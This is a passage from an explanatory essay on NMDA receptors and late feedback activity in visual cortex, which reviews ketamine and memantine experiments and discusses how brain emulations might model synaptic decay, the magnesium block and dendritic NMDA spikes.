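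Sedation is another possible cause. Participants felt more sedated on ketamine, and although the most sedated people were not reliably the most impaired, the sample was again too small to rule sedation out. All participants could also tell which session involved ketamine, so the blinding failed.

Another experiment controls for sedation better by comparing ketamine with dexmedetomidine, a different sedative. Afrasiabi, Austerweil and Casey, in *Predictive feedback, early sensory representations and fast responses to predicted stimuli depend on NMDA receptors*, recorded EEG, the brain's electrical activity at the scalp, while people used one stimulus to predict another. Low-dose ketamine disrupted both the signs of predictive feedback and people's faster responses to correctly predicted stimuli. Dexmedetomidine disrupted neither. Ketamine's effect on feedback therefore probably isn't just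 due to drowsiness, though predicting a stimulus is a different task from separating a figure from its background.

A masking experiment by van Loon, Scholte and colleagues, *GABAA Agonist Reduces Visual Awareness*, complicates the case for NMDA receptors. People had to detect a textured figure before a mask covered it. Meuwese and colleagues report that the NMDA antagonist dextromethorphan had no effect. Lorazepam, a sedative that strengthens GABA-A receptors, impaired detection and altered late brain activity while leaving early activity relatively intact. The dose of dextromethorphan may have been too low, and the drug also acts on other receptors. But the lorazepam result means that a selective loss of late activity is not specific to NMDA blockade in people, as was also the case in anesthetized monkeys. Van Loon (2014) concludes in a doctoral thesis, *The neurochemical correlate of consciousness*,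 that NMDA receptors matter for integrating information from different areas, and that inhibition guides this integration and helps select what reaches consciousness.

Ketamine can also affect perception by increasing transmission through receptors it doesn't block. When it weakens inhibitory neurons, excitatory neurons release more glutamate, which acts on AMPA receptors. *Glutamate and the neural basis of the subjective effects of ketamine* tested this in a brain-scanning experiment that gave people both ketamine and lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug that reduces glutamate release. Lamotrigine reduced many of ketamine's effects. A person on ketamine may therefore have too little NMDA current and too much AMPA current at once, and the texture task can't show which caused the impairment.

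### The same picture before and after recognition

Van Loon and colleagues (2016), in *NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Distorts Object Recognition by Reducing Feedback to Early Visual Cortex*, measured brain activity instead of performance. They used Mooney images, which are photographs reduced to patches of black and white. A typical Mooney image looks like meaningless blots until the viewer has seen the original grayscale photograph, after which the object is obvious.

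The logic resembles that of the figure-ground display. The image on the retina is identical before and after recognition, so any change in early visual cortex must come from what the brain has added. The researchers used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, to compare the patterns of activity each image evoked across many small volumes of cortex. After recognition, the pattern for a Mooney image resembled the pattern for its grayscale photograph more than it resembled the Mooney image's own earlier pattern. The average response fell, but the patterns for different images became easier to tell apart. Both changes appeared in early visual cortex and in part of lateral occipital cortex, a higher area that responds to objects.

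Ketamine distorted these changes only in early visual cortex. If participants had been too confused to recognize the objects, or had forgotten the photographs, the changes in the higher area should have been distorted too. The result therefore fits a failure of signals traveling from higher areas to lower ones, and it agrees with the monkey experiments better than the other human findings do.

The result is less specific than the paper's title suggests. Functional MRI is too slow to separate early responses from late ones, or feedback from the horizontal exchange that feedback may set off. The comparison also spans an episode of learning, so ketamine might have prevented early visual cortex from storing something about the photograph while feedback worked normally. Van Loon and colleagues conclude only that top-down processes "might operate via an NMDA pathway".

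### Three features in one picture

Neither ketamine study had a separate measure of feedforward processing, so neither could show that the drug had spared it. Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing*, designed pictures to provide such a measure. Each picture combines three black Kanizsa discs with three white circles that each have two short legs. An illusory triangle appears only when the notches in the discs face one another. When the legs line up, the circles form a second triangle with no illusory surface. Turning the whole picture upside down changes whether one black disc or two are at the top. These three features vary independently, which gives eight pictures.

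The researchers trained a program, called a classifier, to detect from the EEG whether a given feature was present. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The training data came from a separate task. In the first experiment, participants did this task on a day without drugs. In the second, they did part of it on a day without drugs and part just after taking the pill, hours before memantine reached its peak.

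| Feature | Intended marker of | Decoding peak, experiment 1 | Decoding peak, experiment 2 | Fall in AUC under masking, experiment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local contrast | Feedforward processing | 86 ms | 86 ms | 0.012 |
| Collinearity (aligned legs) | Horizontal processing | 242 ms | 297 ms | 0.026 |
| Illusory triangle | Feedback | 273 ms | 266 ms | 0.123 |

Contrast is the best supported of these markers. A neuron can signal a black disc in its receptive field without any information about the rest of the picture, the signal peaks early, and masking barely affects it.

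The argument for collinearity is that horizontal connections in V1 mostly link neurons that prefer similar orientations, which suits them to joining aligned lines. But the elements were 2.8 degrees apart, farther than the distance at which V1 responds most strongly to alignment, though the longest horizontal connections can span that gap. A higher area could also detect the triangle the circles form and send feedback about it. Timing doesn't help separate the two kinds of recurrence, because collinearity peaked before the illusion in one experiment and after it in the other.

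The illusory triangle has edges where the picture contains none, and Noorman and colleagues cite work in animals and people that links such edges to feedback. Masking abolished the signal in the first experiment, as it should if the signal depends on recurrent processing. However, electrodes over the back of the head can't distinguish activity in a higher visual area that has detected the triangle from activity in an earlier area that has received feedback about it. In eLife's published reviews of the study, one reviewer made the related objection that the illusion may need recurrent processing, but a classifier that detects it may also pick up other activity. Noorman and colleagues accept that the markers are indirect. The markers are good evidence about whether processing is early or late, but weaker evidence about which connections carry it.

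### Better decoding under memantine

In both experiments, participants took 20 milligrams of memantine in one session and a placebo in another, in random order, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. The main task began four hours later, when the drug reached its peak in the blood. Participants felt somewhat less calm on memantine in the first experiment and noticed no difference in the second, so they had much less evidence than the ketamine volunteers for guessing when they had taken the drug.

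The first experiment analyzed 29 men. They watched a rapid stream of red pictures containing two black targets, and afterward reported whether each target had shown the illusory triangle. For the first target, memantine improved decoding overall (*F*(1,28) = 8.33, *p* = 0.007), and the size of the improvement depended on the feature (*F* = 5.16, *p* = 0.011):

| Feature of the first target | Memantine against placebo | Bayes factor for an effect |
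|---|---|---|
| Local contrast | *t*(28) = −0.60, *p* = 0.560 | 0.23 |
| Collinearity | *t*(28) = −1.04, *p* = 0.306 | 0.32 |
| Illusory triangle | *t*(28) = −4.14, *p* < 0.001 | 101.92 |

The minus signs mean that decoding was better under memantine. A Bayes factor of about 102 means the data are about 102 times more probable if memantine affects illusion decoding than if it doesn't. The value of 0.23 for contrast favors no effect by about four to one, which modestly supports the claim that memantine spared feedforward processing.

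Noorman and colleagues had predicted that memantine would impair illusion decoding, but it improved it. They ran a second experiment with 27 new participants, partly to test whether the improvement would replicate. It did when the illusion was unmasked and participants had to look for it (*p* = 0.002, Bayes factor 15.66). This time, one of the two analyses also found an effect on collinearity. That fits the idea that NMDA receptors contribute to horizontal as well as feedback processing, but the effect was weak, and the analysis of decoding over time did not confirm it.

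The second experiment also removed a confound. In the first, participants judged only the illusion, so memantine might have improved decoding of whatever they were attending to. In the second, they judged each feature in turn, and memantine still didn't change contrast decoding when they were judging contrast.

Attention may still matter. For the second target in the first experiment, memantine improved illusion decoding only when there was no mask and the target fell outside the attentional blink. In the second experiment, it did so only when the illusion was relevant to the task. However, an effect that is significant in one condition but not in another doesn't establish that the conditions differ. That requires a significant interaction, meaning a difference between the drug's effects in the two conditions, and the interaction between memantine and attention wasn't significant in either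 experiment. The interaction between memantine and masking narrowly missed significance in the first experiment (*p* = 0.068) and reached it in the second, though decoding of masked pictures was so poor that a drug effect would have been hard to see. Noorman and colleagues still conclude that the effect depends on attention, but their statistics don't establish this.

Memantine did not make participants better at detecting the triangle. In the second experiment, decoding improved where participants were already detecting it almost perfectly, so detection had no room to improve. Detection could have improved with masked pictures, because the researchers had adjusted the masks to keep people at about 75% correct, but memantine improved neither decoding nor detection there. The experiments therefore included no case in which decoding improved and detection could have improved too.

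### Why two NMDA antagonists might have opposite effects

Both drugs block the NMDA receptor by entering its open channel. Noorman and colleagues list several differences between the drugs that might matter more than this similarity.

| | Ketamine | Memantine |
|---|---|---|
| NMDA receptors | Blocks the open channel | Blocks the open channel, but with a different time course and in a different subset of receptors |
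| Some other receptors | Dopamine D2, serotonin 5-HT2 | Several acetylcholine receptors, serotonin 5-HT3 |
| EEG response to an unexpected sound | Weaker | Stronger after a single dose |
| Visual integration | Worse texture discrimination, distorted patterns in early visual cortex | Better decoding of the illusion, unchanged detection |

The responses to sound suggest that the reversal isn't specific to illusory triangles. In most of the studies that Noorman and colleagues cite, memantine helped learning or sensory processing, although it impaired them in several others.

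One possible explanation is that memantine acts through receptors for other transmitters, but this doesn't by itself predict the direction of the drug's effect. Memantine blocks some acetylcholine receptors but may also raise acetylcholine levels, and nobody measured which prevailed in these participants' visual cortex.

Noorman and colleagues give more weight to an explanation involving NMDA receptors outside synapses, on inhibitory neurons. If memantine blocks these receptors more than those at excitatory synapses, it could weaken inhibition, raise acetylcholine and make visual responses stronger and steadier. This idea came partly from an eLife reviewer, who pointed out that NMDA antagonists seem to affect inhibitory cells more than excitatory ones, at least in the hippocampus. But stronger responses alone would not be enough, because in the monkey experiment ifenprodil raised the overall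 response in V1 and still reduced figure-ground modulation. Disinhibition would have to help the feedback signal in particular.

A drug could also improve a classifier's performance by making brain activity less variable from trial to trial, even if the brain represented the triangle no more strongly. But lower variability should also help the classifier decode contrast, unless the drug reduced variability only in the later activity. This explanation is also in some tension with the monkey recordings, in which blocking NMDA receptors beside V1 neurons with APV abolished the usual reduction in variability with attention. If memantine does reduce variability in visual cortex, it probably does so through a different mechanism from the one APV blocked.

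The memantine experiments did not directly test any of these three accounts. However, Noorman and colleagues could check a fourth, raised by the same reviewer, that memantine might have changed how quickly people learned to see the illusion. They divided each experiment into four periods and looked for a drug effect on detection that grew or shrank over time. They found none for the first target (*p* = 0.437) or in the second experiment, and only a trend for the second target (*p* = 0.064). Also, half the participants took memantine first, so any lasting benefit should have carried over into their placebo session.

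Memantine may have changed how electrical activity sums at the scalp without changing what the neurons represent. This possibility, which the reviewers raised, is less interesting but hard to exclude. Noorman and colleagues reply that the same decoding measures closely tracked people's performance in earlier work. That makes the measures credible in general, but it can't show that this change was related to perception.

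Mouse experiments can test the role of inhibitory cells much more directly. In *Contrasting roles for parvalbumin-expressing inhibitory neurons in two forms of adult visual cortical plasticity*, mice had seen one pattern so often that V1 responded 1.76 times as strongly to it as to a new one. Ketamine lowered this ratio to 0.96, but it returned to 1.79 after the drug wore off, so the drug had hidden the effect of familiarity without erasing it. The researchers then gave ketamine to mice that lacked an essential NMDA receptor subunit in one class of fast-firing inhibitory neuron. They concluded that ketamine affects V1 responses through the NMDA receptors on those neurons.

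This supports the idea that inhibitory cells matter but makes the contrast between the two drugs harder to explain. If ketamine also acts through inhibitory cells, then memantine must differ from it either in which of those cells it affects or in whether it reaches receptors inside or outside the synapse. The obvious next experiment is to show the same people the Kanizsa pictures on ketamine in one session and on memantine in another. The masks should allow detection to rise or fall in the condition where memantine improved decoding. If the drugs changed illusion decoding in opposite directions, differences in task or measure could no longer explain the contrast.

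### Separate settings for excitatory and inhibitory cells

If an emulation uses a single number to control the strength of every NMDA receptor, its builder can imitate a drug by lowering that number. The imitation can be wrong even if every receptor in the model has the correct time course.

Suppose the NMDA receptors on an excitatory neuron supply 10 units of excitation, and those on nearby inhibitory neurons produce 8 units of inhibition in the same cell. The net excitation is 10 − 8 = 2. If the builder scales all the receptors by a global setting *s* between 0 and 1, the net becomes *s* × (10 − 8), which can never exceed 2. But a drug that blocks 20% of the receptors on the excitatory neuron and 60% of those on the inhibitory neurons leaves 8 − 3.2 = 4.8, more than double the original net. Any *s* below 1 lowers the net excitation, so the global setting gets the direction of the drug's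 effect wrong.

The numbers are invented, and real neurons don't add up their inputs this simply, but the example describes what memantine may be doing if the inhibitory-cell account is right. A model would then need at least one NMDA setting for excitatory cells and another for inhibitory cells. Receptors outside synapses respond to glutamate that has drifted into the surrounding space, not to a spike on one particular connection. A list of connections has no entry for them, so the builder would have to model them separately, as a property of the cell.

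An emulation might not need such detail if nobody intends to drug it, because the builder could adjust its excitation and inhibition directly. But applying the removal criterion, which means taking the NMDA receptors out of the model, is much like giving a drug. If the builder removes them from every cell and figure-ground modulation disappears, the cause could be missing amplification of feedback or a disturbed balance of inhibition. The builder could tell which by removing the receptors from excitatory and inhibitory cells in separate runs and refitting the model each time.

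## Modeling the synapse: time course, voltage dependence and dendrites

To test whether an emulation needs NMDA receptors, a builder first has to model them. The model could give every connection a second, slower current, or it could track each receptor through a series of chemical states. Tracking states takes far more computation, and simpler models may already supply everything that late activity in V1 requires.

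Most of them are versions of one equation, which gives the current through all the receptors of one type at a synapse:

*I* = *g* · *s*(*t*) · *B*(*V*) · (*V* − *E*)

- *I* is the current. By convention, a negative value means that positive charge is flowing into the neuron and depolarizing it.
- *g* is the maximum conductance, or how easily current would flow if every channel were open and unblocked. It is the closest thing here to the strength of the connection.
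- *s*(*t*) is the fraction of channels that glutamate has opened at time *t*.
- *B*(*V*) is the fraction of those open channels that magnesium is not plugging when the neuron is at voltage *V*. Magnesium doesn't plug AMPA receptors, so for them *B* is always 1.
- *E* is the reversal potential, the voltage at which the current stops. It is about 0 mV for both receptors, so the current shrinks as the neuron approaches 0.

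### From one weight to two decay times

With a generic connection, each spike adds a fixed weight to the receiving neuron's input. The effect lasts only until the neuron's voltage leaks back to rest, with a time constant of about 20 milliseconds in simple models.

A slightly better model gives the connection a current that fades. Each spike raises *s*, which then falls exponentially, reaching 37% of its starting value after one decay time. A more detailed model gives the connection two such currents, one for AMPA and one for NMDA receptors, each with its own strength and decay time.

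Modelers mostly agree on the decay time for AMPA. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, used 3 milliseconds, as did Pastorelli, Yegenoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Simplified two-compartment neuron with calcium dynamics capturing brain-state specific apical-amplification*. For NMDA they used 70 and 43 milliseconds respectively. *Spine Calcium Transients Induced by Synaptically-Evoked Action Potentials Can Predict Synapse Location* gives the NMDA current two decay times, 68 and 444 milliseconds. Those figures come from recordings at 22°C, which the researchers corrected to 34°C by a factor of nearly four, so some of the spread between models may come from how each group handled temperature.

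An example with round numbers shows what the slower current adds. Suppose a feedback axon fires every 20 milliseconds, the decay times are 2 milliseconds for AMPA and 100 for NMDA, and each spike adds one unit to *s* with no upper limit. Between spikes, the AMPA signal falls to less than a hundredth of one percent of its value, so every spike starts again from almost nothing. The NMDA signal falls only to *e*^(−0.2), or 82%. Each new spike adds to what remains of the earlier ones, and the total just after a spike approaches

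1 + 0.82 + 0.82² + … = 1 / (1 − *e*^(−0.2)) ≈ 5.5

times the effect of one spike. The total is 3.5 after five spikes and 4.8 after ten, so most of the growth happens within 200 milliseconds. If the axon then stops, 61% of the NMDA signal is still there 50 milliseconds later, and practically none of the AMPA signal.

Signals from fast synapses can also build up if there are enough synapses. If 50 axons each fire every 20 milliseconds, with their spikes evenly staggered, a spike arrives every 0.4 milliseconds. That interval is one-fifth of AMPA's 2-millisecond decay time, just as 20 milliseconds is one-fifth of a 100-millisecond decay time, so the AMPA signal builds to the same 5.5. V1 neurons have thousands of synapses, so a model with generic connections can produce build-up this way.

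It can't get persistence this way, because the AMPA signal still disappears within a few milliseconds after the axons stop firing. It needs a loop that keeps renewing the activity.

### The magnesium block

The next step adds the magnesium block, which makes the NMDA current depend on the receiving neuron's voltage. The usual formula for it is

*B*(*V*) = 1 / (1 + ([Mg] / 3.57) · exp(−0.062 *V*))

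where [Mg] is the concentration of magnesium outside the cell in millimoles per liter (mM), and *V* is in millivolts. The constants 3.57 (in mM) and 0.062 (per millivolt) set where the block lifts and how steeply.

The formula comes from Jahr and Stevens (1990), in *Voltage dependence of NMDA-activated macroscopic conductances predicted by single-channel kinetics*. They recorded from cultured hippocampal neurons while varying the magnesium concentration over a ten-thousandfold range, and a function derived from single-channel behavior fitted the results well. Their companion paper, *A quantitative description of NMDA receptor-channel kinetic behavior*, describes how magnesium breaks one long opening of a single channel into a burst of very short ones, apparently by interrupting the current while the channel stays open. Averaging this flicker over many channels gives the smooth curve *B*(*V*).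 This is a small, well-documented case of the scale separation that brain emulation depends on, because a model can reproduce the current accurately without simulating individual magnesium ions.

With 1 mM magnesium and *E* = 0, the formula gives these values. The currents are relative to the same receptor's current at −70 mV, with *g* and *s* held fixed.

| Voltage | Unblocked fraction *B* | NMDA current | AMPA current |
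|---|---|---|---|
| −70 mV | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| −40 mV | 0.23 | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| −20 mV | 0.51 | 3.3 | 0.29 |

Depolarization brings the membrane potential closer to the reversal potential, which reduces the driving force on ions through both receptors, so the AMPA current shrinks. Depolarization also unblocks NMDA receptors, which more than offsets the weaker driving force at first. The NMDA current roughly triples between −70 and −40 mV, peaks at about −27 mV and then declines.

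Predictive coding, a theory of perception, suggests how feedback could use this property. In *Predictions not commands*, Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012) treat forward connections as driving and backward ones as modulatory, meaning that backward signals change how a neuron responds to other input. They argue that backward signals must interact nonlinearly because the causes of what we see also interact nonlinearly, as when one object hides another. In this theory, the predictions carried by backward signals mostly suppress activity in lower areas, whereas figure-ground modulation increases it. The theory therefore supports nonlinear feedback more than it explains figure-ground modulation.

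The tripling overstates the change in NMDA current at the cell body. A pyramidal neuron usually fires when its cell body reaches around −50 mV, and the current only about doubles between −70 and −50 mV. Larger and longer depolarizations occur mainly in the dendrites.

The size of the effect also depends on which curve the builder uses. Pastorelli and colleagues use a steeper one, which makes the current grow about elevenfold between −70 and −40 mV. *How to train your neuron*, a recent model of a hippocampal neuron, uses a curve refitted to make the model match several sets of experiments at once. Its midpoint is −6 mV, compared with about −20 mV for the 1990 formula, and the current grows 2.7-fold. Models of human neurons in *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, based on recordings from temporal cortex, predicted a large NMDA conductance at each contact (1.31 nanosiemens, against 0.88 for AMPA)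 and a steep dependence on voltage. A builder who used the 1990 constants to copy a human brain might therefore make feedback too weak in active neurons.

### Subunits, saturation and kinetic schemes

The remaining refinements add more biology, and it is harder to see why late activity in V1 would depend on most of them.

A receptor's subunits mainly affect how fast its current decays. After a brief pulse of glutamate, the current typically decays over tens of milliseconds in receptors with GluN2A and over a few hundred in those with GluN2B. If the decay times are 50 and 300 milliseconds, the signal from the axon in the earlier example builds to 3.0 and 15.5 times the effect of one spike, respectively. The two kinds of receptor depend on voltage about equally, although channels with GluN2A lose their magnesium somewhat faster. A builder can therefore represent the subunits at a synapse reasonably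 well with a mixture of two slow currents.

Feedback signals can decay too slowly for vision, because the eyes move about three times a second. A signal with a 300-millisecond time constant still has 37% of its strength after 300 milliseconds, when the neuron's receptive field probably covers a different part of the scene. With a 100-millisecond time constant, only 5% is left. The magnesium block keeps the leftover signal from having much effect on a neuron that has gone quiet, but if the new image excites the same neuron, the old feedback will strengthen its response as though that response still belonged to the old figure.

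Saturation limits the build-up because a synapse has a fixed number of receptors. Once glutamate has opened most of them, another spike can't add much. If each spike opens a fraction *a* of the channels that are still closed, the signal in the example levels off at 3.8 times the effect of a single spike when *a* = 0.1 and 1.7 times when *a* = 0.5, compared with 5.5 times without saturation. *Magnesium neuroprotection in retinal ganglion cells* includes a similar limit and makes NMDA receptors 250 times more sensitive to glutamate than AMPA receptors. In its equations, 0.05 mM glutamate activates AMPA receptors at 9% of their maximum rate and NMDA receptors at 96%.

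Saturation can greatly increase the computing resources a large model needs. Every synapse needs its own *s*, because a spike's effect depends on what that particular synapse has just received. If the model leaves saturation out, the fading signals of all the synapses of one type on a stretch of dendrite simply add up, and the computer can store one number for all of them. This simplification is fairly accurate when many axons each fire slowly, since they don't use up one another's receptors, and least accurate when one axon fires fast.

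The most detailed option is a scheme in which the receptor moves at specified rates between states such as empty, bound, open and desensitized. Destexhe and Sejnowski (1994) argued for using such schemes for both synapses and voltage-dependent channels, and objected that a current with a fixed shape makes the neuron harder to analyze as a dynamical system. A scheme can also include the magnesium block. In *Calmodulin Activation by Calcium Transients in the Postsynaptic Density of Dendritic Spines*, each state of the receptor has a blocked and an unblocked version, and magnesium enters the channel at a rate of 2,000 per second, so the block adjusts to a new voltage within half a millisecond. In real receptors, part of the current takes several milliseconds longer to unblock.

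That delay could matter for calcium entry and learning, where the exact order of spikes counts. Figure-ground modulation develops over tens of milliseconds, so a lag of a few milliseconds in the block should barely change it.

### Matching the steps to late activity in V1

The table lists features of late V1 activity seen in the recordings and drug experiments. For each, it gives the simplest synapse model that would produce the feature directly and something else in the network that might produce it instead.

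| Feature of late activity | Simplest synapse that supplies it | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Starts well after the first response | Generic weight with a delay | None needed |
| Builds up gradually and outlasts its input | One slow decay time | A loop of fast synapses |
| Falls under APV while the first response mostly survives | Separate AMPA and NMDA currents | Separate weights for feedback and feedforward connections |
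| Raises strong responses more than weak ones | Magnesium block | A firing threshold, or calcium channels in the dendrite |
| Falls under ifenprodil while overall firing rises | GluN2B set separately in excitatory and inhibitory cells | Retuned inhibition |

The evidence for the fourth feature comes from prefrontal cortex, so it remains a hypothesis for V1. If the hypothesis is wrong, a slow current without the block might be enough. None of the features clearly requires saturation or a kinetic scheme.

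If a builder wants to reproduce only the late activity, and not a brain's response to drugs, the main candidates for necessary synaptic detail are a slow decay and the magnesium block. Each has a possible replacement, which she would have to try before calling that detail necessary.

### NMDA spikes and feedback to the upper dendrites

The neuron modeled so far has a single voltage. In a real pyramidal neuron, a thin dendritic branch can be at −20 mV while the cell body is near rest, and the magnesium block can have effects in that branch that a slow decay can't reproduce.

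When several nearby synapses on a branch release glutamate together, they depolarize it slightly. That drives some magnesium out of the channels and lets in more current, which depolarizes the branch further. If enough channels take part, the process becomes self-sustaining, and the branch stays strongly depolarized for tens of milliseconds. This is called an NMDA spike. Unlike an ordinary spike, it is local and doesn't travel down the axon to other neurons. In the one-compartment model in *Location-Dependent Effects of Inhibition on Local Spiking in Pyramidal Neuron Dendrites*, activating 15 channels left the response just below the threshold for an NMDA spike, and activating 21 took it above.

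The sharpness of the threshold depends heavily on the block curve. Suppose the only currents in a branch are a leak that pulls it toward −70 mV and an NMDA current through channels that glutamate holds open. The branch settles at the voltage where the two currents balance. With the 1990 formula, raising the NMDA conductance from 2.9 to 3.7 times the leak conductance moves the branch smoothly from −50 to −30 mV. With the steeper curve that Pastorelli and colleagues use, the branch stays below about −57 mV until the NMDA conductance reaches about 21 times the leak, then jumps to about −5 mV. It doesn't drop back until the conductance has fallen to about 8 times the leak, which takes around 40 milliseconds with their decay time.

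This matters for feedback because much of it arrives on the tuft, the fine branches at the top of the apical dendrite. Pastorelli and colleagues place the tuft sites in their model about 1,000 micrometers from the cell body, compared with 200 for the sites on the lower dendrites. An ordinary synaptic current loses most of its strength over such a distance. An NMDA spike is large enough to help trigger a calcium spike in an excitable zone near the top of the apical trunk, and the calcium spike can make the cell body fire a burst. (This is the connection between dendrite and cell body that anesthetics break in mice.)

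If V1 uses this route, then the position of a feedback synapse on the dendrite matters as well as its strength. Synapses close together on one branch can jointly start an NMDA spike, while the same number scattered over the tuft may not. A table of connection weights between pairs of neurons omits these positions. A scan detailed enough to trace the branches would contain them, so the builder should keep them when she turns the scan into a model. Some feedback axons from V2 end in layer 5 instead, where a signal has less distance to travel and may not need an NMDA spike.

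Calcium spikes can also combine feedback with feedforward input in the dendrite, without NMDA receptors. Pastorelli and colleagues first built a neuron with two compartments, a cell body and an upper dendrite with calcium channels, and tested it by injecting current directly. A pulse to the cell body alone produced one spike and a pulse to the dendrite alone produced none, but the two together produced a burst of three, because the spike from the cell body traveled back up and helped trigger a calcium spike. To get a burst from the dendrite alone, the team had to raise the peak of its pulse from 1,345 to 1,830 picoamperes. This neuron strengthens feedback when feedforward input is also present, and the test involved no synaptic receptors. An emulation might therefore not need the magnesium block if it includes calcium spikes, although strengthening a whole neuron's response is cruder than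 strengthening the input to one branch.

### How large a network it takes to imitate one neuron

Beniaguev and colleagues measured how much NMDA receptors complicate a neuron by finding how large an artificial network had to be to imitate the neuron. The networks had layers of simple units that each add up weighted inputs and apply a fixed nonlinear function to the total. More layers let a network combine its inputs in more complicated ways.

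They trained networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from a rat's touch cortex, with synapses all over its dendrites and a dozen kinds of ion channel. They gave the model random input spikes, and the networks learned to predict its voltage and output spikes from the same input, millisecond by millisecond. For comparison, they also trained networks to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up weighted inputs, leaks charge, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. They scored spike prediction by AUC, the measure used in the memantine experiments, where 1 is perfect.

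| Neuron to imitate | Network that was good enough | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1 hidden unit | 0.997 |
| Layer 5 neuron, NMDA receptors removed | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Layer 5 neuron, complete | 7 layers of 128 channels | 0.991 |

The neuron without NMDA receptors kept all its branches, its other ion channels and even its occasional calcium spikes, but one layer was enough to model it. The receptors therefore accounted for nearly all the extra depth.

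The version of the study published in 2021 gives a range of five to eight layers for the complete neuron, according to *Paper of the month September 2021* (2021) from ELSC, the Jerusalem brain research center where Beniaguev and colleagues work. They stress that these figures are upper limits, because their training may have missed a smaller network. Researchers who later trained their own version point out in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* that the original fit is already nearly as good with four layers. So "seven layers" is best taken as a sign that the neuron is much harder to imitate with NMDA receptors than without them.

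Without NMDA receptors, the networks learned weights of essentially zero for synapses on the apical tuft, so activity there was almost useless for predicting when the neuron would fire. With the receptors, tuft synapses had substantial weights, and their influence was spread over a longer time than that of synapses nearer the cell body. In this model, a feedback signal that arrived only at the tuft would have almost no effect on the neuron's firing without NMDA receptors.

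But the model wasn't refitted after the NMDA receptors were removed. Each synapse had an AMPA conductance of 0.4 nanosiemens in both versions, so the tuft lost a large part of its excitation along with its NMDA receptors. Stronger AMPA synapses on the tuft, or more excitable dendrites, might restore its influence. The input was also random, so it probably activated synapses in combinations that never occur during ordinary vision. An emulation of V1 therefore doesn't necessarily have to reproduce the neuron's full complexity.

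A smaller experiment in the same study supports that caution. Beniaguev and colleagues found that a network with four hidden units could imitate how one branch of a layer 2/3 neuron from mouse visual cortex, with nine NMDA synapses, affected the cell body. One unit responded to activity moving from the tip of the branch inward, and another combined prolonged input near the tip with precisely timed input closer in. A single branch is evidently fairly simple, and the deep network seems to have been necessary because a whole neuron has many such branches that affect one another.

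Human neurons may be harder to simplify than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that a model of a human layer 2/3 neuron could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, researchers trained networks of a fixed size on different neurons and gave higher scores to neurons whose networks did worse. According to *FCI neuron TCNs*, a Hugging Face page with the trained networks from the version published in 2026, the study covered 24 neuron models and used three-layer networks. A neuron scores 1 if its network reaches an AUC of 0.9, and 0.5 if the AUC is 0.99. Human neurons scored higher than rat neurons, partly because their dendrites are larger and branch differently, and partly because their NMDA receptors are denser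 and more nonlinear. A simplified neuron model that works for a rat could therefore fail in an emulation of a human brain.

### Replacing the receptor equations with a fitted unit

If an artificial network can imitate a neuron, a builder could put the network into the emulation and leave out the receptor equations. Beniaguev and colleagues found that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model. A different network, in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, reproduced how the combined AMPA and NMDA response grows nonlinearly with more input, and how two inputs produce a stronger response when they arrive close together.

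These results show that an emulation doesn't need the equations themselves. They don't show that generic connections are enough, because the fitted network's weights encode the slow decay and the voltage dependence. Under the removal criterion, installing such a network amounts to putting the detail back in another form. The builder still needs a detailed model with the right receptor constants to produce the training data. If those constants are wrong, the network will reproduce the resulting errors, however closely it fits the data.

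A reduced neuron model is a compromise. Replacing one-compartment neurons with the two-compartment neuron of Pastorelli and colleagues added only about 4% to the running time of a network of 12,500 neurons with 1,250 synapses each, because most of the computation goes to synapses and spikes. They then fitted an even simpler rule, called ThetaPlanes. It takes the currents into the cell body and the upper dendrite and returns a firing rate from one of three flat surfaces: one for silence, one for ordinary firing, and one for the fast firing that comes with calcium spikes.

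ThetaPlanes captures how feedback and feedforward input combine, but it was fitted to constant currents, so nothing in it builds up over 100 milliseconds or persists after the input stops. A builder would have to calculate a slow synaptic current first and feed it into ThetaPlanes, which would reintroduce at least the NMDA decay time.

To model branches realistically, Pastorelli and colleagues extended the neuron to 16 sites, most of them on the lower branches and the tuft, and gave the synapses there both AMPA and NMDA currents, including the full formula for the magnesium block. They simplified the shape of the dendrites using a method that *The Neural Analysis Toolkit Unifies Semi-Analytical Techniques*, a 2026 paper on the software, also recommends for simulating dendrites with NMDA spikes efficiently. In dendrites this simplified, the block adds one more formula to evaluate at each site,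 so there is little reason to omit it just to save computing time.

Other units do not use the biological equations. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) built networks from units that sum their inputs in groups, much as dendritic branches do, and pass the sums through a small internal network. Each unit stores the results in several memories that fade at different rates. These memories give the unit slow time courses, and its current state affects how it responds to new input. These are the two main properties an NMDA receptor contributes. For a fixed number of adjustable parameters, networks with units of intermediate complexity performed best. When the researchers quadrupled the number of parameters allowed for a layer, the best design went from 512 units with 15 memories each to 1,024 units with 25 each.

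That is some evidence that very simple units waste resources. But the networks were trained to add spoken digits and to predict the next character in Wikipedia text, and neither task requires units to behave like V1 neurons. To use such units in an emulation, a builder would have to fit each one to a particular neuron and then check that the units still worked when connected.

A good fit at the level of whole neurons can also be misleading. Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, illustrates this with an invented neuron that has two branches with three inputs each. The neuron fires with probability 0.06 at baseline, 0.46 when all three inputs on one branch are active, and 0.86 when all six are. Two active inputs on a branch have no effect, a crude version of the threshold for an NMDA spike. Dehghani then fitted a simple additive model, in effect a set of generic weights,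 at three levels of detail. Given the six separate inputs, the model captured 55% of the information they carried about the neuron's firing. It captured 81% when given one summary value for each branch and 99% when given a single value for the cell body.

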